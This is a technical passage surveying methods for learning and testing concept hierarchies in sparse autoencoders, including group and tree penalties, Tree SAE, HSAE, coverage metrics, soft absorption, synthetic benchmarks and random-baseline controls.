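- **The wrong tree allows too much.** Omitting a link never excludes a true support. In the penguin example, the bird-only tree has a squared error of 3.7 relative to the input, compared with 6.7 for the correct DAG at the same $\lambda$, because the DAG shrinks the penguin coefficient more.
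- **The atoms can avoid the constraint.** A merged atom at a free root reconstructs a corgi token perfectly without using the "dog" branch.

Researchers can also mistakenly reject a correct tree. If the tree is deep, it can reconstruct worse than a flat dictionary because the plain tree penalty shrinks specific concepts repeatedly. Refitting the selected coefficients by least squares would remove this shrinkage, and researchers could then compare trees with the same number of active atoms. The comparison should also include other trees of the same size and depth, such as randomized ones, because a flat dictionary is too easy to beat.

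Groups estimated from the data can also be wrong. *Learning under Latent Group Sparsity via Diffusion on Networks* (2025) warns that when the group structure is weak or noisy, clustering the variables first can produce completely wrong groups and make the group lasso that follows ineffective.

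## Learning the groups from data

Researchers can learn groups from data, but choosing the groups with the lowest penalty works poorly. With the usual weights, the resulting groups are useless, and with other weights, the result depends largely on which weights are chosen. Researchers therefore have to choose groups using prediction error on held-out data, a separate signal such as correlations, or an additional prior. Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs), Tree SAE and HSAE, learn parent–child links during training. Both reduce feature absorption compared with ordinary SAEs, but neither chooses links by checking whether one concept contains the other.

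### Why the lowest penalty is a poor guide

Suppose training could change the groups as well as the codes. With disjoint groups and unit weights, the triangle inequality gives

$$\sum_g\|a_g\|_2\ \ge\ \Big\|\sum_g a_g\Big\|_2=\|a\|_2,$$

where each $a_g$ has zeros outside its group. The right side is the penalty for one group that contains every atom. With square-root weights, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

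$$\sum_g\sqrt{|g|}\,\|a_g\|_2\ \ge\ \sum_g\|a_g\|_1=\|a\|_1,$$

which is the penalty when every atom has its own group. For the code $(3,4)$, unit weights give 5 for one group and 7 for two, while square-root weights give 7.07 for one group and 7 for two.

Both inequalities hold for every code, so collecting more data doesn't help. Unit weights lead to a single group whose atoms are all active or all inactive, and square-root weights lead to the lasso. Trees have a similar problem, because the tree penalty with unit weights is never lower than the lasso penalty, so deleting every link never raises the penalty.

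Weights between these extremes can favor a sensible grouping, but the result then depends largely on the weights chosen. For example, if a group of size $k$ has weight $k^{1/4}$ and two atoms have coefficients of 1 whenever they are active, merging them into one group lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.68 on tokens where both are active and raises it from 1 to 1.19 on tokens where only one is. The merger lowers the average penalty if both atoms are active on more than about 37% of the tokens where either is. Changing the exponent can move that threshold anywhere between 0% and 100%.

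### Clustering before fitting the penalty

The simplest separate signal is correlation. In *Tree-guided group lasso for multi-response regression with structured sparsity*, Kim and Xing (2012) used it to group genes when searching for genetic variants that affect the activity of many genes. Genes that work together tend to have correlated activity, so Kim and Xing built a tree by repeatedly merging similar clusters of genes. Each leaf is a gene, and each internal node is a cluster. For every variant, the penalty has one group per node, containing the variant's coefficients for all the genes at or below that node.

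The tree also determines the weights. Each internal node $v$ has a height $h_v$ between 0 and 1, which is small when its genes are tightly correlated. The weight of its group is $1-h_v$ times the product of its ancestors' heights, and the weight of a leaf is just the product of its ancestors' heights. For example, suppose genes 1 and 2 form a cluster of height 0.3, and gene 3 joins them at the root, which has height 1. The cluster then has weight 0.7, genes 1 and 2 each have weight 0.3, gene 3 has weight 1, and the root has weight 0.

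The weights that apply to any one coefficient add up to 1, so genes deeper in the tree don't carry a larger total weight. A variant that affects only gene 1, with a coefficient of 1, has a penalty of 1. A variant that affects genes 1 and 2, with coefficients of 1 each, has a penalty of 1.59. If it affects genes 1 and 3 instead, the penalty is 2. The heights have to come from the clustering because lowering a height never raises the penalty. If they were learned during training, they would all fall to zero, leaving a single group.

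Kim and Xing tested the method on simulated data with 60 responses, 200 predictors and 150 samples. It predicted better than the lasso and than a group lasso that selected each predictor for all responses or none, even when they replaced the correct tree with one estimated from the responses. Removing the estimated tree's upper nodes, which joined weakly correlated responses, made little difference to the error. The useful information was therefore mostly in the small clusters of strongly correlated responses, which is discouraging for learning the broad upper levels of a concept hierarchy this way.

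Clustering atoms into groups first requires a dictionary for the activations, and the right similarity measure depends on whether that dictionary is correct. If the "corgi" atom has fully absorbed the "dog" direction, the two atoms are never active together, so clustering by joint activity would separate them. Clustering by cosine similarity would group them, because their cosine is 0.71. With the correct atoms, "dog" is active on every corgi token but the cosine is zero, so only clustering by joint activity would group them.

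When the dictionary is also unknown, one can cluster the data instead of the atoms. *A Tree-based Dictionary Learning Framework* (Budinich and Plonka, 2020) repeatedly splits the training data in two. One atom is the overall average, and each split adds another atom, equal to the difference between the averages of its two parts. Suppose the data are dog tokens, a quarter of them corgis, with activation $p+r$ for corgis and $p$ for other dogs. The overall average is $p+0.25\,r$, and the split between corgis and other dogs gives exactly $r$. The method therefore finds the corgi-specific direction, although the general atom still contains part of it.

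In image reconstruction, the method was faster than K-SVD, a standard dictionary-learning algorithm, but usually slightly less accurate. A more serious limitation for language is that each split assigns each data point to only one branch. A token that involves both dogs and tax law would have to go into one branch, even though its code should use atoms from both.

### Pruning a tree that is too large

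A researcher can also start with a tree that has too many branches and let training remove some. Mairal and colleagues added a second penalty to the tree-structured dictionary learning of Jenatton and colleagues:

$$\Omega_{\text{joint}}=\sum_g\ \max_i\ \max_{j\in g}\,\big|a^{(i)}_j\big| ,$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the code of image patch $i$. For each subtree $g$, this takes the largest coefficient that any patch uses. The only way to avoid the charge for a subtree is to stop using it on every patch, so the penalty tends to remove whole branches from the dictionary. It expresses a further prior, that a branch should stay only if enough of the data needs it.

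They tested this on denoising, starting from the predefined tree that had performed best. With 50,000 training patches and up to 400 atoms, the full problem involved a graph with about 40 million vertices, which was too large to solve repeatedly. They therefore trained mostly with the current tree fixed and pruned it every few steps using 10,000 random patches. At a noise level of 0.2, for pixel values between 0 and 1, the pruned tree did significantly better than both flat dictionaries and predefined trees over some range of penalty strengths. They saw no significant improvement with less noise.

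Pruning can only delete branches, so it cannot move "corgi" to a different parent. The maximum in the penalty also puts rare concepts at a disadvantage. Suppose "dog" is active on 1% of tokens and "corgi" on 0.01%, with equally large coefficients. The penalty for keeping either atom is the same, but removing "corgi" adds only about a hundredth as much to the average reconstruction error as removing "dog", so specific concepts would tend to disappear first.

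### Choosing groups by held-out error

Bilevel learning selects the groups that predict new data best. It has an inner problem, which fits the codes for given groups, and an outer problem, which changes the groups to lower the error on held-out data. Frecon, Salzo and Pontil (2018), in *Bilevel learning of the Group Lasso structure*, applied it to many regression problems that share the same disjoint groups. In the notation for activations, their method solves

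$$\min_\theta\ \sum_t\big\|x_t^{\text{val}}-D_t^{\text{val}}\,\hat a_t(\theta)\big\|_2^2,\qquad
\hat a_t(\theta)=\arg\min_a\ \tfrac12\|x_t-D_ta\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{l}\|\theta_l\odot a\|_2 .$$

The vector $\theta_l$ contains a 1 for each atom in group $l$ and a 0 for every other atom, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The inner problem uses unit weights, so a single large group would always have the lowest penalty on the training data. Choosing the groups by their held-out error makes other groupings possible.

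Searching over all zero–one memberships is infeasible, so Frecon and colleagues let each atom divide its membership among several groups, in fractions that add up to 1. They also replaced the usual group lasso solver with one whose output changes smoothly with $\theta$. The procedure then repeats three steps:

1. Solve the inner problem approximately, with a fixed number of iterations.
2. Differentiate the held-out error through those iterations to find how it depends on the memberships.
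3. Adjust the memberships to lower the error, and rescale them so that they are valid fractions again.

On synthetic data with 100 features in ten groups and 500 regression problems, Frecon and colleagues came close to the accuracy of a group lasso that used the true groups. When they allowed 20 groups instead of ten, nine of the extra groups stayed empty and the tenth contained very few features. Results improved with more regression problems, which is encouraging for language models because every token provides another one. In a small test on real data, with 60 genes described by 50 features, using the learned groups gave a lower prediction error than the lasso.

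The method has many local minima. If every atom starts with equal membership in all the groups, nothing distinguishes one group from another, so Frecon and colleagues added small random numbers to the starting values. The result can therefore depend on the random start. The method also handles only disjoint groups, so it can't learn a hierarchy.

Activations raise two more difficulties. Each observation is one coordinate of an activation, so holding out data means fitting a token's code to some coordinates and predicting the others, which leaves fewer coordinates for recovering the code. The membership table is also very large, because the number of groups is unknown and the table has to allow as many groups as atoms. With 16,384 atoms, it has about 268 million entries.

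Rounding the final fractions to 0 or 1 has no guarantee of giving good groups. Venturini, Patracone and colleagues (2023), in *Relax and penalize*, instead add the penalty

$$\frac1\varepsilon\sum_i\theta_i(1-\theta_i),$$

which is zero only when every membership is 0 or 1. They prove that for small enough $\varepsilon$, this problem has exactly the same best solutions as the original zero–one problem. In practice, solvers find local minima, and when $\varepsilon$ is small every zero–one assignment is a local minimum with respect to the memberships. Moving slightly away from it raises the added penalty faster than it can lower the error. Venturini and colleagues therefore reduce $\varepsilon$ gradually, and found the method competitive with rounding. It ensures definite groups, but not the right ones.

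Another option is to put a further prior on the groups. Frecon and colleagues describe a method by Shervashidze and Bach that uses the latent group lasso to learn how relevant each group is, but note that it becomes too slow with many features and assumes that the same groups matter in most of the regression problems. That assumption fits language poorly, because most tokens share few concepts with other tokens.

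### Tree SAE assigns children by training loss

*Tree SAE* learns the dictionary and the tree together. The atoms belong to two or four levels, and each atom has one parent, which can be any atom at an earlier level or an artificial root that is always active. A gate enforces the hierarchy rule:

$$a_j=\begin{cases}\tilde a_j & \text{if the parent of } j \text{ is the root or is active},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise},\end{cases}$$

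where $\tilde a_j$ is the encoder's output before gating. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors from using only the first level, the first two levels, and so on, which discourages absorption.

The loss could not select the tree directly. Attaching every atom to the root would remove all the gates, and with the best possible codes this can never make reconstruction worse. Tree SAE therefore uses a separate rule to assign parents. For each possible parent $p$, it adds up the training loss on all the tokens where $p$ is active, which gives a total $C_p$. It then assigns children one at a time, each to the parent with the largest value of

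$$\frac{C_p}{k_p+1},$$

where $k_p$ is the number of children that $p$ already has. If three parents have totals of 60, 30 and 10, six children go four to the first, two to the second and none to the third. Some parliaments allocate seats to parties with the same formula, known as the D'Hondt method.

To approach these target numbers, training moves only dead children, those inactive for more than 10 million tokens. It does this every 3,000 steps at first and less often later. Halfway through, it attaches the remaining dead atoms to the root so that they can become active without a parent.

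The rule gives new children to parents whose tokens have a high total error, whatever those parents represent, so it favors frequent atoms. If the loss per token is the same, an atom active on 20% of tokens gets about 200 times as many children as one active on 0.1%. A child learns what to represent only after it has a parent, by reducing the error on that parent's tokens. It could learn a subtype of the parent, or something unrelated that often appears in the same text. *Tree SAE* itself argues that a child that is active only when its parent is active need not be related to it in meaning.

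The main tests used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 atoms, 500 million training tokens and 32 to 80 active atoms per token. The comparison included a TopK SAE, a Matryoshka SAE and the matching-pursuit SAE:

- **Absorption:** Tree SAE did about as well as the Matryoshka SAE and better than TopK, while matching pursuit did worse than TopK.
- **Reconstruction:** Tree SAE was better than both TopK and Matryoshka, but matching pursuit was best.
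- **Parent–child pairs:** Tree SAE found substantially more pairs that met its designers' definition of a hierarchy.

The last test used a linear probe trained to detect when the child is active. A pair counted as correct if the parent's and child's atoms were both among the five most similar to the probe's direction. Tree SAE did best, partly because its training loss encourages this alignment. It also did best when the researchers ignored its tree and inferred every SAE's pairs from which atoms were active together, so its advantage doesn't come only from having an explicit tree.

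Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, which suggests that they had specialized. In the two-level version, parent and child atoms had an average absolute inner product of 0.044 in pairs where the child was never active alone. This is consistent with a child storing only its difference from the parent, but random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions would average about 0.029, so unrelated atoms would have similar inner products.

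*Tree SAE* lists its many dead atoms as a limitation. Gating naturally produces them, because a child gets no gradient from the reconstruction error when its parent is inactive. The rule assigns children to parents active on as few as one token in 50,000. Children of such a parent could get that gradient on only about 10,000 of 500 million tokens, and deeper atoms can have even fewer useful tokens.

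Reassignment brought the share of dead atoms close to zero in a four-level test that also trained dead atoms to predict the remaining error at every level. Without reassignment, 8% of the third level stayed dead. The main experiments trained dead atoms this way only at the first level, which improved reconstruction but left more atoms dead. The designers suggest replacing the strict gate with a softer one, which would let more children learn but would no longer guarantee the hierarchy rule.

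### HSAE assigns parents by similarity

The HSAE of Luo and colleagues trains four SAEs together without gates. The SAEs have 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 atoms, and each one reconstructs the whole activation. Every 5,000 steps, the method links each atom in a larger SAE to a parent, the atom in the next smaller SAE with the most similar encoder weights. The 20% of atoms with the weakest matches get no parent, since some concepts may not belong to a hierarchy.

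Two additions to training make the links matter. The constraint loss for a parent $p$ with children $C_p$ is

$$\Big\|a_p d_p-\sum_{j\in C_p}a_j d_j\Big\|_2^2 ,$$

which is small when the children together contribute the same vector as the parent. It has a weight of 0.01. Training also replaces a parent's contribution with the sum of its children's contributions 5% of the time, although the formula as printed would do so 95% of the time.

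An HSAE child is therefore an alternative to its parent rather than an addition to it. For a corgi token with activation $p+r$, the "dog" atom in a small SAE might contribute $p$, while the "corgi" atom in a larger SAE has to contribute $p+r$, because that SAE reconstructs the token by itself. The constraint loss is then $\|r\|_2^2=1$, or 0.01 after weighting. Leaving out $r$ would avoid this loss but add 1 to the larger SAE's reconstruction error, so the child can still specialize. The hierarchy connects four separate codes of the same token, whereas the tree penalty applies to a single code that contains both parent and child.

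Luo and colleagues compared HSAE with four SAEs that they trained separately and linked afterward using the same similarity rule. The table shows how often a parent was active when its child was, and how often a child was active when its parent was:

| Model and layer | Parent active, given child: HSAE | Separate SAEs | Child active, given parent: HSAE | Separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 75% | 65% | 40% | 33% |
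| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 77% | 66% | 43% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 80% | 73% | 46% | 40% |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 18 | 35% | 31% | 20% | 18% |

Training the SAEs together helped in every case, but most of the agreement was already present in the separate SAEs. If the hierarchy rule always held, the first two percentage columns would be 100%. Children were active without their parents 20% to 25% of the time in Gemma and 65% in Qwen. A language model that judged pairs from examples of their activations also found more valid parent–child relations in HSAE.

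HSAE explained about as much variance as the separate SAEs. In the largest dictionary, its average absorption score was 7.8%, compared with 15.6% for the separate SAE, although reducing absorption wasn't an explicit aim. In the smallest dictionary, HSAE's score was slightly higher, at 1.7% compared with 1.2%.

The ablations used a mismatch score that compares when a parent is active with when at least one of its children is. The score was 36.1 for the separate SAEs and 21.3 for HSAE. Removing the constraint loss raised HSAE's score to 29.7, while removing the random replacement raised it only to 22.2, so the constraint loss accounted for most of the improvement. Forcing every atom to have a parent raised the score to 24.0. Fixing the tree early in training raised it to 24.2, which suggests that the first links are often poor.

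### Early links, reused data and competing trees

In both autoencoders, early links can influence the final tree. Tree SAE moves only dead atoms, so a child that remains active keeps its parent even if another atom would suit it better. HSAE updates its links every 5,000 steps, but between updates its constraint loss makes the contributions of linked atoms more alike. This could also make their encoders more similar, in which case the next update would be more likely to keep a poor link than to replace it.

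Using the same data to build the groups and to evaluate them can also make the groups look better than they are. Kim and Xing clustered yeast genes into a tree by their activity and predicted that activity from genetic variants. They report lower errors in ten-fold cross-validation, but not whether they left each fold's test data out of the clustering. If they included that data, the tree already contained information about the values it helped to predict. Bilevel learning carries a similar risk, because it picks the groups with the lowest error on held-out data. Frecon and colleagues avoided it by measuring the final error on a third set of data.

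HSAE's constraint loss directly rewards a parent for being active when its children are, so the agreement between parents and children partly measures what training optimized. The language model's judgments are more independent evidence, since training didn't use them. But its input for each atom was the ten strongest examples and five others chosen with a preference for strong activations, so it could miss weaker activations that don't fit the relation.

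New data cannot show which of two trees is correct when both fit equally well, just as two sets of groups can sometimes give the same code the same latent penalty. Suppose dog tokens again have activation $p$, or $p+r$ for corgis. The correct tree has $p$ as the parent and $r$ as the child. A reversed tree has $p+r$ as the parent and $-r$ as the child, so every dog is a corgi by default and the child means "not a corgi". Both trees obey the hierarchy rule with non-negative codes and reconstruct every token perfectly.

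Tree SAE's loss distinguishes these two trees only by the fraction of dog tokens that are about corgis. With the codes just described, the first level of the correct tree has a squared error of 1 on each corgi token, and the first level of the reversed tree has the same error on each dog token that isn't about corgis. The two losses are equal if half the dog tokens are about corgis, and the reversed tree has the lower loss if more than half are.

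A concept with two parents causes a different tie. Suppose the directions for "bird", "swimmer" and the penguin-specific part are orthonormal, and the "penguin" atom in a large HSAE dictionary contains all three equally. Its cosine with each parent is then 0.58. If the encoder weights point the same way as the atoms, small differences from training decide which parent "penguin" gets. Both links are correct, but HSAE and Tree SAE allow only one parent per atom.

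## Testing whether a recovered hierarchy is real

Most tests of a learned hierarchy check whether the parent is active whenever the child is. Unrelated atoms can pass this test, and an SAE that only lets a child activate when its parent is active passes automatically. Stricter tests on image encodings found mostly shallow hierarchies and widespread soft absorption, in which a strong child weakens its parent. Several controls could distinguish a discovered hierarchy from an imposed one, but researchers have mostly applied them to single atoms rather than to parent–child links.

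### Activation coverage

The usual measure is activation coverage, the share of the child's active tokens on which the parent is also active:

$$\text{coverage}(p,c)=\frac{\#\{x: a_p(x)>0 \text{ and } a_c(x)>0\}}{\#\{x: a_c(x)>0\}} .$$

A pair counts as parent and child if its coverage exceeds a chosen threshold. In the corgi example, coverage is 1 for the correct dictionary and 0 if the "corgi" atom has fully absorbed the "dog" direction. Coverage therefore detects complete absorption well, but it provides little evidence about meaning.

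*Tree SAE* gives two counterexamples from its own trees for GPT-2 small. In the first, the parent is a "PCA feature", an atom that points roughly along the direction in which activations vary most. It was active on 20% of the test tokens and had no discernible meaning, yet had perfect coverage of many interpretable atoms. Its high activity can't fully explain this, because a parent that was equally active but independent of its child would have a coverage of only about 20%. The gate may explain some of the rest, since a parent automatically has perfect coverage of every atom that training places under it.

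In the second counterexample, the parent atom responds mainly to words about time, such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays". Two of its children are active in similar contexts. A third responds to political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", and is active only where the parent is weakly active. Coverage counts any positive coefficient, so these weak activations count as much as strong ones.

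A gate could also cause such weak activations, because keeping a parent barely active lets a useful child contribute. But an ungated Matryoshka SAE contained an unrelated pair with a coverage of 0.98, so gates aren't the only cause.

High coverage is not evidence that the hierarchy in Tree SAE or the H-SAE as a whole is real, because their gates fix coverage at 100% whatever the atoms mean. It is also not evidence for a graph that a researcher builds by linking pairs with high coverage, because those pairs were chosen for it.

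### The reconstruction condition

*Tree SAE* adds a second condition, that both atoms should help to reconstruct the child concept. If $d_c^*$ is the true direction of that concept, and $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the parent's and child's atoms, the score is

$$S(p,c)=\min\big(d_c^{*\top}d_c,\ d_c^{*\top}d_p\big).$$

The true direction is unknown, so the designers estimate it with a linear probe for the child's activity, as they did in their test of parent–child pairs. The score is low for both counterexamples. For the ten children they tested, the PCA atom ranked only within the top 20,000 of 24,576 atoms by similarity to the probe.

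The new condition can't replace coverage. One child of the time atom responds to "Monday", but the time atom ranked third in similarity to the Monday probe, behind an atom for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly". The prefix atom would be the better parent if judged by direction alone.

The score also can't detect absorption. Let $p$ again be the "dog" direction and $r$ the difference between corgis and other dogs, so that the corgi concept points along $(p+r)/\sqrt2$. With the correct atoms, parent and child both have a cosine of 0.71 with this direction. If the corgi atom has absorbed the dog direction, its cosine rises to 1, but the parent's stays at 0.71, so the score doesn't change.

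A more serious difficulty is that a probe may miss part of the concept's direction. Suppose corgi tokens have activation $p+r$, other dogs have $p$, and all other tokens have zero. The probe with the widest margin between corgis and everything else points along $r$, because the dog direction $p$ doesn't help distinguish corgis from other dogs. The correct parent then scores zero. Real probes can keep some of the parent's direction, as the Monday probe did, but the amount depends on their training data and regularization.

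Tree SAE's designers report that some pairs in their own trees still violate the condition.

### Seven requirements for a concept hierarchy

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues proposed a broader test in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* They drew on earlier work on taxonomies and semantic networks, and gave each requirement a measure that needs no human labels:

| Requirement | Measure |
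|---|---|
| Interpretability | Similarity among the images that activate an atom, called its monosemanticity |
| Hierarchical abstractness | Share of links in which the child has higher monosemanticity than the parent |
| Sibling similarity | Similarity between the typical images of a parent's children |
| Activation implication | Activation coverage |
| Activation dominance | When both are active, how often the parent's coefficient is at least as large as the child's |
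| Frequent refinement | How often an active parent has at least one active child |
| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation between the parent's coefficient and its strongest child's, on images where some child is active |

The second measure treats monosemanticity as a sign of specificity, because images of corgis resemble each other more than images of animals do. In the known hierarchy of ImageNet categories, the child scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of links.

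Activation dominance is harder to justify. A correct dictionary violates it whenever the difference that defines the child is larger than the parent's component, as it was for "bird" in the word-vector example. Grandien and colleagues expect dominance only on average, because a model may have higher confidence that an image shows an egg than that the egg comes from a chicken.

The definition of a hierarchy is also loose. It counts "tennis racket" as a child of "tennis", although a racket is not a kind of tennis. A high score therefore doesn't show that the links are is-a relations.

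### Six autoencoders on image encodings

They compared an ordinary TopK SAE with five structured designs: EWG-SAE, the H-SAE, the matching-pursuit SAE and two Matryoshka SAEs, one with nested dictionaries and one with nested sparsity levels. The latter uses a single dictionary that must reconstruct the input with 64 active atoms, with 128, and so on up to all 6,144.

The SAEs were trained on whole-image encodings from CLIP and DINOv2, and on image patches at layer 26 of Gemma 4 E2B, a multimodal model from Google. Gemma received no text prompt, so the study provides no direct evidence about language, and nobody has yet shown that its results hold for text.

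Only the H-SAE has a built-in hierarchy. For the other designs, the researchers built a graph after training, linking two atoms if their coverage, with each image weighted by the child's coefficient, was at least 0.9. They then removed small isolated groups, atoms with very many children, and links that a longer path made redundant. Removing atoms with many children should exclude parents like the PCA feature. Weighting by the child's coefficient doesn't help with the politics example, because a weak parent activation still counts in full.

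The table shows the graphs for CLIP, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Atoms in graph | Links | Atoms at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2,641 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the hierarchies had essentially two levels. The ordinary TopK SAE did fairly well on abstractness and sibling similarity, so structured training isn't necessary for finding related atoms. EWG-SAE, which was designed to discover hierarchies, did not improve on it and often scored slightly worse.

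The matching pursuit SAE produced an empty graph, even though *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents it as a way to extract hierarchical features. Its step-by-step encoder makes similar atoms less likely to be active together. When the researchers instead linked its atoms by a form of cosine similarity, they got a graph of 504 atoms, but the child was more specific than its parent in only 3% of links.

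The H-SAE had the opposite problem. Its parents and children were consistently active together, as its gate requires, but the children were almost never more specific than their parents. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, while the images that most activated one of its children had no clear theme. The researchers see this mainly as a failure to learn coherent child atoms. Their version had only 361 parents with 32 active at a time, so an average parent was active on about 9% of images. A larger H-SAE with narrower parents might do better.

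Nested sparsity produced the only deep hierarchy. One branch went from birds to chickens and then to roosters, hens and eggs, although the bird atom also had a child for angels. Another put swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under "pool", probably because CLIP learns from captions, where all three share that word.

Some of this depth may come from several versions of the same concept instead of finer distinctions. The average overlap between siblings was 0.32 for nested sparsity and 0.02 for TopK, where overlap is the number of images that activate both siblings divided by the number that activate either. About 1,700 atoms had an overlap above 0.5 with their closest sibling. Specificity also rose clearly only between the first and second levels.

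### Soft absorption

Both Matryoshka designs reduced hard absorption, in which the child switches the parent off. All the designs still showed soft absorption, in which the parent's coefficient falls as the child's rises. The conditional correlation was positive on average for every design but negative for many parents in each.

The partial merging predicted for the group penalties would produce this pattern. Suppose a token contains the dog direction with strength $P$ and the corgi difference with strength $C$, and the corgi atom points along $r+\delta p$. The corgi atom then supplies $\delta C$ of the dog direction, so the "dog" coefficient needed for exact reconstruction is

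$$a_{\text{dog}}=P-\delta C .$$

If $P$ and $C$ are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between the two coefficients is $-\delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This is about $-0.30$ at the tree penalty's optimum of $\delta=0.31$ and $-0.45$ at the latent penalty's optimum of $\delta=0.5$.

But a correlation of zero doesn't rule out soft absorption. If inputs that are strongly "dog" also tend to be strongly "corgi", so that $P$ and $C$ have a correlation of 0.31, merging at $\delta=0.31$ brings the measured correlation to zero. There could therefore be more soft absorption than the negative cases show, even where the average correlation is positive.

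Coverage doesn't detect soft absorption, because the parent remains active. A tree can therefore satisfy the hierarchy rule on every input and still give misleading strengths for its general concepts. Grandien and colleagues suggest that fixing this may require less sparse codes.

### Planted hierarchies

In synthetic data, researchers know the true hierarchy and can check whether an SAE finds it. The tree in *From Flat to Hierarchical* had 20 nodes in 20 dimensions, so the dictionary didn't need more atoms than dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a much harder test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees in which each node above the bottom level has four children. A child is active only when its parent is, siblings are never active together, and a child's strength grows with its parent's.

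The SAEs had 4,096 atoms and were trained on 200 million samples. Each atom was scored by how well it detected its best-matching feature, using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The Matryoshka SAE, which has nested dictionaries, scored highest at about 0.88, whereas supervised probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The features were therefore linearly detectable, but the SAEs didn't fully isolate them. Hedging probably explains part of the gap, because the SAEs had only a quarter as many atoms as features.

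Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor feature recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further while its recovery got worse. Its success on the 20-node tree therefore doesn't carry over to crowded dictionaries, and choosing a method by reconstruction error can lead to the wrong choice.

These scores concern single features, and an SAE could find both "dog" and "corgi" without linking them. The benchmark's data could also be used to test links. Its trees contain 2,688 features with children, and picking one at random as the parent would be right only about 0.04% of the time, so even a modest share of correct links would be clear evidence of recovery.

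Data with no hierarchy are just as useful, because any parent–child link found in them is false. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated such data with 3,200 independent features ($p$) in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 ($k$) active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Recovery is hard in this setting because $k\log(p/k)$ is about 102, close to the number of dimensions. But TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, so the dictionary was learnable in that case.

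Korznikov and colleagues' result matters for hierarchies mainly because an SAE that misses most of the features also misses most of the true links between them. The features their SAE did find were almost all common ones, so a tree built from them would have few specific concepts. They didn't count false links.

### Random trees and random networks

Training fits an SAE's atoms to whatever tree it is given, so the most direct control for imposed structure is to train the same SAE with a shuffled tree. Each parent would keep its number of children, but those children would be chosen at random. If the shuffled tree scored as well as the learned one, the score would reflect the training method and not the language model. A search found no study that had tried this control on an SAE.

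Ablations by Luo and colleagues suggest why a shuffled-tree control is needed. HSAE had lower parent–child mismatch than separately trained SAEs. Fixing its tree early in training kept 80% of that improvement, and limiting every parent to two children kept 90%. Luo and colleagues take the small loss from the two-child limit as a sign that concepts naturally have more than two branches. But three different trees achieved similar scores, so low mismatch is weak evidence for any one of them. An early tree isn't random, though, so a shuffled tree might do much worse.

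Zhang and colleagues came closest to a random control in their WordNet study, where they drew 500 sets of random sibling groups and obtained $p=0.002$, the smallest value that 500 draws allow. However, they shuffled the word families used to evaluate a finished SAE rather than a tree used to train it, so the control can't show how much structure a tree penalty would add by itself.

A second kind of control replaces the trained language model with an untrained one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, reconstruction and automatic interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. They did not test hierarchies, but the HSAE study's language-model judgments of parent–child pairs also rely on examples of what activates each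 atom, so those judgments need the same control.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized part of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs whose atoms stayed at or near random starting directions, or whose encoder weights stayed random, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The headline comparisons were close:

| Measure | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
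| Concept detection with few atoms | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Training could still put a good deal of information into the atoms of the mildest of these random baselines, which only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. An atom at that limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept orthogonal to its starting direction, far above the typical value of about 0.02 for random directions. Even so, the comparison shows that poorly learned directions can score well on the standard measures, and a hierarchy built from those directions would have the same problem.

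### Agreement across training runs

If a hierarchy belongs to the language model, retraining the sparse autoencoder (SAE) from a different random seed should recover it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the features in an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B were shared across runs. TopK SAEs were less consistent than L1 SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

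A parent–child link can reappear in another run only if both of its atoms do. If 30% of atoms reappear, at most 30% of links can, and only 9% would if parents and children reappeared independently. Grandien and colleagues report that their graphs were stable across runs, with 2,120 ± 42 atoms for TopK on CLIP. That stability is in the size of the graph, so two runs could each produce about 3,000 links and still have few in common.

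The matching rule also affects the result. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) follows Paulo and Belrose in pairing atoms one to one between runs. A pair counts as a shared feature if the encoder and decoder pairings agree and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7.

This rule can overlook complete absorption. Suppose one run learns the correct atoms $p$ and $r$, and another learns $p$ and the merged atom $(p+r)/\sqrt2$. The merged atom has a cosine of 0.707 with $r$, just above the threshold. The encoder weights for "dog" are $p$ in the first run and $p-r$ in the second, and their cosine is also 0.707. Both pairs therefore count as shared features, although "dog" is active on corgi tokens only in the first run. A test of links should also compare when the atoms are active.

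*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a more encouraging account of the disagreement. Across models, layers and SAE types, stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features each had little effect on their own and responded mostly to rare surface forms. In a synthetic model, different runs recovered the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into atoms differently.

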